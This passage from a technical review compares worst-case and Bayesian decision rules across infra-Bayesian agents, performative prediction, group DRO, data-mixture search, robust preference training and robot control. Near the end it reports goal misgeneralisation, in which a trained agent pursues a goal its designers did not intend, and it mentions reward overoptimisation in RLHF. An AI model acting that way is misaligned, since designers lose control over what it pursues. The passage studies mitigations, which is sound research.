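| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

In the simulations, the agent chose the best policy at each level of predictor accuracy and earned the calculated reward. Aryal and colleagues present this as a success for infra-Bayesian decision theory, since a causal decision theorist, who considers only what an action causes, would take both boxes even against a perfect predictor.

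But they gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, and they write that there is "nothing to be learned" in this setting. Its beliefs contained no ambiguity, so the worst case for each policy was the expected reward. Any program that evaluated the formula above at a list of values of $p$ and picked the best one would make the same choices. The agent succeeds because it compares whole policies, and the worst-case rule does not contribute.

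The rule would have mattered if the accuracy had been uncertain. If the agent knew only that $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.9, always taking one box would guarantee an expected payoff of at least 5, and always taking both would guarantee at least 2. Choosing between them with equal probability would give 5.5 whatever $\alpha$ was, so that is the maximin policy. A Bayesian who considered every accuracy in the range equally likely would always take one box and expect 7. This version would have distinguished the two kinds of agent, though not obviously in the infra-Bayesian's favour.

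The test also doesn't distinguish the agent from an evidential decision theorist, who treats an action as evidence about the state of the world and also takes one box. According to a discussion under *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, the two make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in counterfactual mugging. They also differ on XOR blackmail. In this problem, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost \$1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter demanding \$1,000 only if either there are termites or the owner will pay, but not both. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. An agent that compares policies refuses, because the policy of paying costs \$10,990 on average and the policy of refusing costs \$10,000.

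### Performative prediction and its robust version

Machine learning researchers study similar feedback under the name performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2020. People react to a deployed model with parameters $\theta$, as loan applicants do to a bank's lending rule, so the data follow a distribution $D(\theta)$. The aim is to minimise the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(\theta,Z)]$, which depends on $\theta$ both directly and through people's reactions.

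A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, and performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once people had reacted to it. In the driving example, careful driving is stable, with a loss of 35, because retraining the car on data from pushy drivers would make it careful again. Assertive driving is optimal, with a loss of 25. Performative stability is nearly the same as ratifiability in Bell and colleagues' work and goes wrong for the same reason. Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where the deployed policy changes the rewards and transition probabilities.

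Modellers rarely know exactly how people will react. Songkai Xue and Yuekai Sun therefore proposed a distributionally robust version in 2024, which draws an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ around the expected reaction to each model:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\mathbb{P}\in\,\mathcal{U}(D(\theta))}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

This gives each decision its own set of distributions, just as the car's designers gave each driving style its own range of pushy drivers. So combining policy dependence with a worst-case set has a mainstream counterpart, at least when the whole policy is treated as one decision.

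Newcomblike decision processes can also describe much of what robust Markov decision processes leave out. Their rewards can depend on what the policy would do in other states, so they can represent counterfactual mugging and the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. They also let the environment respond to the agent's exact action probabilities, whereas infra-Bayesian policies are deterministic. But each Newcomblike decision process specifies a single known response to the policy, with no Knightian uncertainty.

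Infra-Bayesianism's more distinctive contribution is that it uses contradictions to turn a policy-dependent problem into a process with hidden states and fixed rules. A prior can include hypotheses of this form alongside ordinary ones, and the agent can update on them without abandoning its plan. Kosoy told AXRP that an agent that repeatedly plays a pseudocausal game will converge to the payoff of the best policy if its prior includes the right hypothesis. Bell and colleagues' learners have no such guarantee. However, Kosoy's claim concerns an ideal agent. A much cruder learner could also discover one-boxing by keeping to each policy long enough for the predictor to adjust and then comparing the totals. In problems with many steps, that learner would have far too many policies to try, so the practical value of the infra-Bayesian encoding depends on finding an algorithm that searches them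 more efficiently.

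## Have worst-case objectives improved trained neural networks?

Worst-case objectives have made some neural networks more accurate on rare kinds of data, but simpler methods have often done nearly as well. These objectives also have a problem with large networks that they don't have with the planning algorithms in earlier sections, because a large network can fit its training data so completely that no reweighting increases its loss.

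### Classifiers and rare groups

Group DRO, which uses the mixture set described earlier, trains a network to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is highest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests it on three tasks in which a clue usually gives the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from land birds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually go with contradiction. Each combination of label and clue is a group, and the smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

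The algorithm needs to know the group of every training example. It starts with equal weights on the groups and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the example's loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

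This takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training. But with standard settings it hardly helped on two of the three tasks. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted virtually every training image, and both classified only 41.1 percent of the worst group correctly in the test. If the loss on every training example is close to zero, so is every weighted average of those losses, and the weights no longer matter. (On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy did rise from 60.0 to 76.9 percent, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the outcome as no improvement.)

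They kept the network from fitting every training example, either by raising the usual penalty on large network weights by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or by stopping training early. The network then had to make some training errors, and the group weights influenced which groups those errors fell in. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6 percent on Waterbirds and 86.7 percent on CelebA, while ordinary training fell to 21.3 and 37.8 percent because its errors were concentrated in the small groups.

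Those gaps exaggerate the benefit, since nobody would choose such a strong penalty for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods using settings chosen separately for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The middle column is for a network trained on examples from every group equally often.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
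| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal weights account for more than four fifths of the gain on the two image tasks. An adjustment for sampling error also helped group DRO. It adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, which at $C=2$ is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. Together with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

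In theory, fixed weights can't always replace the worst-case objective. When the loss is convex, some weighting of the data leads to the robust model, though finding that weighting requires solving the robust problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such a weighting may not exist. Suppose the only available models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. The third has the lowest worst-case loss, but under any weighting one of the other two has an average loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third.

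*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with more careful tuning. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each combination five times, and added a fourth task, recognising toxic comments. One of their simple methods, subsampling, discards data until every group is the same size as the smallest.

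| Task | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Ordinary training scored 22 points higher here than in 2019 on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA, probably because the search for good settings was wider. Group DRO still has the highest average across the four tasks, but only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three, subsampling averages 82.2 percent and group DRO 81.3, and each pass through the data takes 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO.

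MultiNLI remains a success for the worst-case objective, since weighting the groups equally also failed there in 2019. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the network does badly, so it can avoid this problem when a small group is easy.

All these methods also depended on someone knowing which groups mattered. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose every method's settings. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 points for subsampling. Both drops were larger than the difference between the methods.

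### The training mixture of language models

Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict text from a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the proportions:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, treating each source as a group, and record how the weights change.
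3. Average these weights over the whole run and train a large model in the ordinary way on text in those proportions.

In step 2, nature looks for the source with the highest excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i^{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of source $i$ and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Subtracting the reference loss makes the objective resemble the minimax regret rule more than maximin. Some text is hard for any model to predict, and a plain worst-case objective would put weight on it even if there was little left to learn from it. When Xie and colleagues left out the reference loss, the resulting mixture gave smaller gains.

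On The Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, a search with models of 280 million parameters raised the share of one large web source from 11 to 61 percent and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture predicted text from all 22 sources better than one trained on the default mixture. Its average accuracy on five tests was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The search used 8 percent as much computation as training the large model. On a second collection, with eight sources, the first round of the search brought no clear gain over equal shares, but a second round performed as well as proportions that developers had tuned on the test tasks.

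The model trained with group DRO was less successful. At 280 million parameters it beat ordinary training on 19 of the 22 sources, but at 1 billion it was worse on all of them. The reference model's excess loss is zero by definition, so the larger robust model did worse than the reference model on the objective it was trained to minimize. The source weights it produced were still useful, since an ordinary model of the same size trained on the resulting mixture learned more than twice as fast as the baseline. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger robust model did poorly because its training scaled the losses instead of drawing text in the new proportions. DoReMi therefore shows that a worst-case search can find a good mixture, but it is poor evidence that the search solves the worst-case problem.

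Later comparisons were less favourable to DoReMi. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Compared with equal shares, DoReMi improved perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three cases and worsened it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. They trace this to DoReMi's update rule, which uses only each source's own loss and ignores how much training on one source helps with another. The models were small, and the score was an average over the sources, which DoReMi does not minimise. However, the DoReMi paper's case for the method also rested largely on better average performance.

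The result also depends on the mixture the search starts from. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) started DoReMi either from equal shares or from the mixture of OLMo, an openly documented language model. At the largest training budget, starting from equal shares gave a higher loss on all five tests. On a set of programming problems, the loss was 3.74 with equal shares and 1.19 with OLMo's mixture.

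Many newer methods don't use a worst-case objective. *RegMix* (2024) trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. On The Pile, it gave 87 percent of the weight to the same web source and almost none to arXiv, so it shifted the mixture in the same direction as DoReMi without using an adversary. *Olmix* (2026) compares several such methods, using small models with as few as a million parameters. DoReMi remains a standard point of comparison. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) tests its method against DoReMi, and *GEM* (2026) uses DoReMi as one of its mixing strategies.

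### Preferences and reasoning

After this first stage, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judgements without a separate reward model. Either way, the people who later use the model, or the questions they ask, may differ from those in the data.

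Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define an ambiguity set around the data for both methods. In each small batch of comparisons, the worst case moves a fixed share of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. With a batch of ten and a share of 0.1, this drops the comparison with the lowest loss and counts the one with the highest loss twice. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on two others. They report that the robust reward models were more accurate on average, with marked gains on reasoning. Their convergence proof for the reward model assumes that rewards are linear in known features, which isn't true of these networks.

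*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses KL and Wasserstein balls instead and also reports consistent gains, for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. An automatic reward model supplied the preferences, and the tests used different reward objectives. This shift between scoring rules is controlled, but it may not resemble the differences between real groups of users. The paper's theory for simpler models suggests that robustness needs a lot of data, because the estimation error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons. *TPO* (2026) formulates robust DPO as an optimisation problem with three nested levels.

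Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, report larger and more specific gains. They start from a standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each mathematics problem and training favours the answers that score above the average for that problem. Their first variant changes how much each problem counts:

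1. Sort the problems into bins by how often at least one of eight answers has recently been correct.
2. Keep a running average of the training loss in each bin.
3. Scale up the updates from each bin by the exponential of that average, within limits.

The second variant instead changes how many answers the model writes for the problems in each bin, while keeping the overall average at four. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

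| Parameters | GRPO | Problems reweighted | Answers reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, or about 9 to 13 percent in relative terms. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, which can overstate the performance of a method whose accuracy fluctuates. The figures are also averages over ordinary benchmarks, so they don't measure robustness. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, reweighting raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9 to 39.6 percent.

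It is also doubtful that the worst-case objective explains the gains. The reweighting favoured problems that were far from the hardest. They were in bins 6 to 8, where, by the paper's definition, at least one of eight answers is correct 60 to 90 percent of the time. One possible reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the average for its problem, so the scores cancel when the loss is averaged over the answers, and the remaining loss has little to do with how often the model fails.

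The second variant is a form of efficient sampling, with no real opponent. Extra answers reduce random error in training, and the error is smallest when the number of answers per problem in each bin is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, writing two answers for each problem in the first and six for each in the second cuts the average error variance to 1, from 1.25 with four answers for every problem. This variant did about as well as the adversarial reweighting.

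### Robots and simulators

Roboticists have used worst-case training to prepare controllers for conditions that differ from those in the simulator. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained a simulated walker together with an opponent that pushed it off balance. They alternated between training the walker against a fixed opponent and training the opponent against a fixed walker. They reported that the resulting controllers coped better with changes in mass and friction. The opponent approximates the worst case, but because it is also a trained network, it may miss more damaging disturbances.

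Domain randomisation, a common alternative, varies the simulator's friction, masses and other properties at random and trains the controller for the best average result. Formally, it puts a prior over simulators and follows the Bayesian rule. Take a robot with these hypothetical rewards:

| Gait | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 |
| Careful | 60 | 50 |

If a fifth of the simulated floors are wet, the fast gait averages 84 and the careful one averages 58, so domain randomisation selects the fast gait. Maximin selects the careful gait, which domain randomisation would select only if more than 57 percent of the floors were wet.

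A controller with memory could instead test the floor for a few steps and then choose the gait that suits it. Ignoring any reward lost during those steps, it would average 90, so training with domain randomisation favours learning to adapt. Under maximin, this controller ranks no higher than one that always walks carefully, because both score 50 on a wet floor.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, makes a similar distinction. Its tasks can disturb an agent's observations, actions, rewards or the dynamics of its environment. The easier tests add random noise, while in the harder ones an attacker disturbs the observations or actions to reduce the agent's reward. A good score under random noise is weak evidence of good worst-case performance, and even a good score against the attacker doesn't guarantee it, since a stronger attacker might reduce the reward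 further.

### Penalties that already contain a worst case

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that adding a suitable penalty on the policy to an ordinary Markov decision process is the same as making it robust to uncertain rewards. If common training methods use such penalties, they are already robust to uncertain rewards, even if nobody designed them to be.

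RLHF is an important case. Its second stage usually maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before this stage. For any single prompt, the Donsker-Varadhan formula from the section on distributionally robust optimization gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;=\;\inf_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\delta],\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

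Here $\delta(y)$ is the amount by which nature lowers the reward of answer $y$. At $\beta=0.1$, nature can lower the reward by at most 0.07 for an answer that the reference model gives half the time, and by up to 1.38 for one that it gives once in a million. Standard RLHF therefore guards against a reward model that overrates answers the reference model would almost never give. This is relevant to a known problem that Mandal and colleagues call overoptimization, in which training raises the measured reward while the true reward falls.

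An entropy bonus rewards a policy for acting randomly. Apart from a constant, it is the same penalty with a uniform reference policy. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) lists a 2022 paper by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine among the few earlier works that connect robustness with regularisation in reinforcement learning.

The equality holds for every policy, so it doesn't require training to find the best one. But it covers only the uncertainty set that matches the penalty. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* makes explicit that the regulariser depends on the uncertainty set, so a penalty chosen for convenience may correspond to a set that leaves out the errors the designer fears. In RLHF, for example, the set that matches the KL penalty includes changes to the rewards for each prompt but not changes to which prompts people send. Mandal and colleagues guard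 against new prompts by optimising for the worst prompt distribution within a ball around the original one, and they keep the KL penalty in the objective, so the two kinds of robustness can be combined.

Derman and colleagues show that uncertain transitions also require a term that depends on the values of the states, in addition to a penalty on the policy. If two possible next states have values of 10 and 0, an error of 0.1 in their probabilities can lower the expected return by 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9. If both have a value of 5, the same error has no effect. An entropy bonus of fixed size doesn't change with these values, so by itself it can't reproduce the worst case over transition probabilities.

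Much of current practice therefore includes some robustness to reward errors, through penalties that developers can justify on other grounds. The evidence for explicit worst-case objectives comes from research models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some of the researchers work for large developers, including Google DeepMind and Tencent, but their experiments don't show that any developer has trained a leading model with such an objective. Xie and colleagues report that Google used downstream tasks to tune the mixture of training data for PaLM, an earlier leading model.

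## What happened when an infra-Bayesian agent was built, and what does its caution cost?

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues described what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, and nobody seems to have published another since. The agent avoided a trap that caught a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but in worlds without the trap it earned less than half of the attainable reward.

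The agent is tiny compared with the networks in the previous section. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, such as bandits, and considers only a small number of hypotheses. The paper appeared at a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference.

### Inside the agent

An infradistribution is usually an infinite set of a-measures (scaled distributions with offsets). The agent stores only the corners of this set that can matter for a worst case. The update is linear and creates no new corners, so the agent only has to update the ones it stored.

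Aryal and colleagues build every belief from three elements. A single a-measure describes an environment without ambiguity. A classical mixture averages several infradistributions with fixed weights, like those in a prior. A Knightian mixture pools the a-measures of several infradistributions without weights, and the worst one determines the value of a policy. The mixtures can be nested, so an agent can average over one question and assume the worst about another.

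Nesting can require a lot of computation. A classical mixture combines one a-measure from each component, so ten components with two corners each can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and thirty can produce more than a billion.

In a bandit, the agent summarises its history by how often it has pulled each arm and how often the arm has paid. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the worst-case expected reward of each policy on a fixed list.
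2. Pick the policy with the highest value and draw an action from it.
3. Update the a-measures on the observation and rescale the set.

As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same possible success rates as a Bayesian agent's prior. The two agents behaved identically in four two-armed bandits, so the code reproduces Bayesian learning when there is no ambiguity, as the theory requires.

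### Two arms with known ranges

In the first test of ambiguity, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Some unknown process picks new probabilities every round, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2.

Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one pair of probabilities. An agent certain that arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4 pulls arm 1, and loses 0.5 per round if the probabilities are actually 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

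This is a weak test, because few Bayesians would be certain of one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, but they argue that the ranges alone don't determine a prior, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent can use the ranges directly.

A robust Markov decision process can use them directly too. With one state and an interval for each arm, it would compare 0.3 with 0.4 and pull arm 2. Aryal and colleagues discuss robust reinforcement learning as related work but report no results for a robust agent, so their results don't show any advantage over the older method.

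They also measure regret, although their agent maximises worst-case reward. An agent that minimised worst-case regret would pull arm 2 with probability 0.625 and arm 1 otherwise. Its expected regret would never exceed 0.19 per round, provided nature could not see which arm had been drawn.

### The trap bandit

In the second experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000.

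The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward but, unlike the Bayesian agents, assigns no probabilities to whether the world is safe or risky. Greedy agents always choose the arm with the highest current value, while Thompson-sampling agents draw a hypothesis from their current beliefs and act as if it were true. The table gives total regret at the end of a run.

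| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
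| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The paper gives neither the number of rounds nor the chance of a catastrophe, but the results fit 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance per pull. If so, the trapped arm is worth $0.7-10=-9.3$ per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. A regret of 9.6 then corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, and 960 to 100 pulls. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls.

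The infra-Bayesian agent therefore seems to learn quickly which arm gives rewards more often, and then avoids it. In a safe world this is a mistake, but the agent can't discover it, because the arm it keeps pulling behaves the same way in both kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret grows linearly. At 0.4 per round, its regret would reach about 400 after a thousand rounds in a safe world.

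The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior appears to pull the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63 percent, close to the reported 65 percent.

### How wrong must the prior be?

A prior of 1 percent on the risky world is an extreme error when 99 percent of worlds are risky. Under the inferred numbers, a greedy Bayesian who gives the risky world probability $p$ values the better-paying arm at $0.7-10p$ and the other at 0.3. It avoids the trap whenever $p$ is above 4 percent, and the threshold is the same while the agent is unsure which arm pays more. A Bayesian who thought both kinds of world equally likely would have done about as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky worlds and about as badly in the safe ones.

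A Bayesian agent that planned for all 100 rounds would be slightly bolder, because it could try the higher-reward arm and stop pulling it after the first catastrophe. In a risky world, where that arm is trapped, the agent would pull it about 63 times on average, for an expected regret of 609. Always taking the other arm gives an expected regret of 40 in a safe world. The next table shows expected regret for both plans, excluding the first few rounds, when the agent learns which arm is which.

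| Worlds that are risky | Always avoid the better-paying arm | Pull it until the first catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6 | 6.1 |
| 6.2% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 304 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 603 |

The cautious plan has higher average regret than the Bayesian one if fewer than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. The Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 in mostly safe worlds exaggerates this gap, because a median doesn't reflect rare catastrophes. Even with those catastrophes included, the cautious plan's expected regret there is more than six times the Bayesian's.

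The infra-Bayesian agent did have one advantage, in that nobody had to estimate the trap's probability. Someone still had to think of the trap and include it in the set.

### The objection that maximin is too cautious

The same complaint is common in mainstream work. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that worst-case training typically produces overly conservative policies. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin and Zhou, 2025) makes the milder claim that distributionally robust policies may do badly in scenarios more likely than the worst one.

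A larger set can make the agent too cautious, but it can also make it bolder. Suppose the trap bandit's set also contains a world in which both arms are trapped. The better-paying arm's worst case is still $-9.3$, but the other arm's falls from 0.3 to $0.3-10=-9.7$. The maximin agent now pulls the better-paying arm, although the only change is an added danger.

Part of the infra-Bayesian reply is that the agent can have an ordinary prior over several hypotheses and take the worst case only within each. Imagine an agent playing a bandit while a meteor might destroy everything. It gives weight 0.95 to a hypothesis on which the bandit behaves normally, with arms worth 0.7 and 0.3, and weight 0.05 to a hypothesis on which anything could happen. The second hypothesis has a worst case of 0 whatever the agent does, so the arms are worth

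$$0.95\times0.7+0.05\times0=0.665\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95\times0.3+0.05\times0=0.285.$$

The meteor lowers the value of both arms but doesn't change which is better. If the agent instead put both hypotheses into one set without weights, both arms would be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

Some actions, such as calling one's family, might still matter a little if the meteor came. If the call gains 0.02 in that case and loses 0.01 otherwise, the weighted agent doesn't call, because $0.05\times0.02$ is less than $0.95\times0.01$. An agent that took the worst case over the meteor would always call.

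The weights also fix the example with two trapped arms. If that world is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 5 percent and the original set has 95 percent, the better-paying arm is worth $-9.3$ and the other $-0.2$, so the agent avoids the trap again.

But this reply doesn't prevent caution from making the agent lose reward in the original trap bandit. The agent can avoid the trap in the risky world, so the hypothesis that includes that world still affects its choice. Suppose the agent gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis "safe or risky" and the remaining weight to "safe". It avoids the higher-reward arm when $w$ is above 4 percent, the same threshold as for a greedy Bayesian. The designer therefore still has to choose $w$.

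Another reply is that learning can narrow down the hypotheses and so reduce the reward lost to caution. This works when mistakes are small enough to learn from. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers regret bounds for supra-MDPs. In the trap bandit, however, only the dangerous action is informative. An optimistic learner like Kosoy's IUCB would act on the hypothesis "safe", which predicts 0.7 per round, until a catastrophe refuted it. It would learn the truth in the same way as the Bayesian with the wrong prior.

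### Bayesian risk measures

A Bayesian risk Markov decision process keeps a posterior distribution over models and ranks policies by a risk measure over it, rather than by their average value. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses conditional value at risk, the average value over the worst part of the posterior. The agent is an ordinary Bayesian when that part is the whole posterior, and approaches a worst-case planner as that part shrinks towards zero.

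In the trap bandit, an agent might give the risky world a probability of 1 percent and judge each arm by the worst tenth of its posterior. The risky world makes up a tenth of that part, so the higher-reward arm is worth $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times(-9.3)=-0.3$. The agent takes the other arm, which is worth 0.3. An agent that uses the worst tenth avoids the trap if its prior on the risky world is above 0.4 percent.

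This is still mathematically a worst case over a set, because conditional value at risk for the worst tenth equals the lowest expectation over all distributions that raise no model's posterior weight by more than a factor of ten. Unlike a fixed ambiguity set, this one follows the posterior and shrinks as data come in. Wang and Zhou prove that, for a given policy, the pessimism falls like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ observations, so four times as much data halves it.

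For the tiger managers, the estimated risk of extinction without protection was 8 percent a year, and doing nothing was the better choice if the risk was below about 10.3 percent. Using only the worst tenth of the posterior adds about 1.75 standard errors to the estimate. If extinctions continued at the same rate, the managers would need roughly 440 observed years before doing nothing became the best choice, compared with about 590 under the 95 percent confidence set. Using only the worst hundredth would raise this to about 1,000 years. The fraction of the posterior used therefore has the same role as the radius of a ball.

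The theorem assumes that the agent keeps collecting data on the actions its policy takes, so it doesn't help with an arm that the agent avoids. Wang and Zhou add exploration by drawing a few models from the posterior instead of computing the risk measure exactly. To approximate the worst tenth, they draw ten models and, in their bandit algorithm, use the lowest value. If the risky world has a posterior probability of 1 percent, ten draws would miss it about 90 percent of the time. In the trap bandit, such an agent would usually pull the trapped arm, even though an agent using the exact risk measure would avoid it.

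Lin and Zhou let the policy depend on the posterior as well as the state, so the agent can plan for what it will learn. This creates infinitely many possible belief states, which their algorithm approximates with a finite set that it gradually extends. Both papers assume that the agent's prior is over a family of models that includes the true one. Bayesian risk measures therefore make the agent's caution adjustable, but they don't solve nonrealizability.

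### Training for minimax regret

Under minimax regret, by contrast, an environment where no policy can earn anything has no influence on the choice, because every policy has zero regret there. Formally, minimax regret is maximin after subtracting from each environment's reward the most that any policy could earn there.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In one of their tasks, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to run to the corner instead.

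If the cheese is outside the corner in 1 percent of the mazes and the reward is at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward can therefore settle on this behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best worst-case regret can't have this problem. If the agent can see the whole maze, such a policy comes within 0.01 of the best possible reward for every distribution over the available mazes.

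In practice, an adversary keeps a collection of mazes in which the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A more advanced version also creates similar mazes by editing these. Domain randomisation misgeneralised in the corner task until about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1 percent, and some did so at lower percentages.

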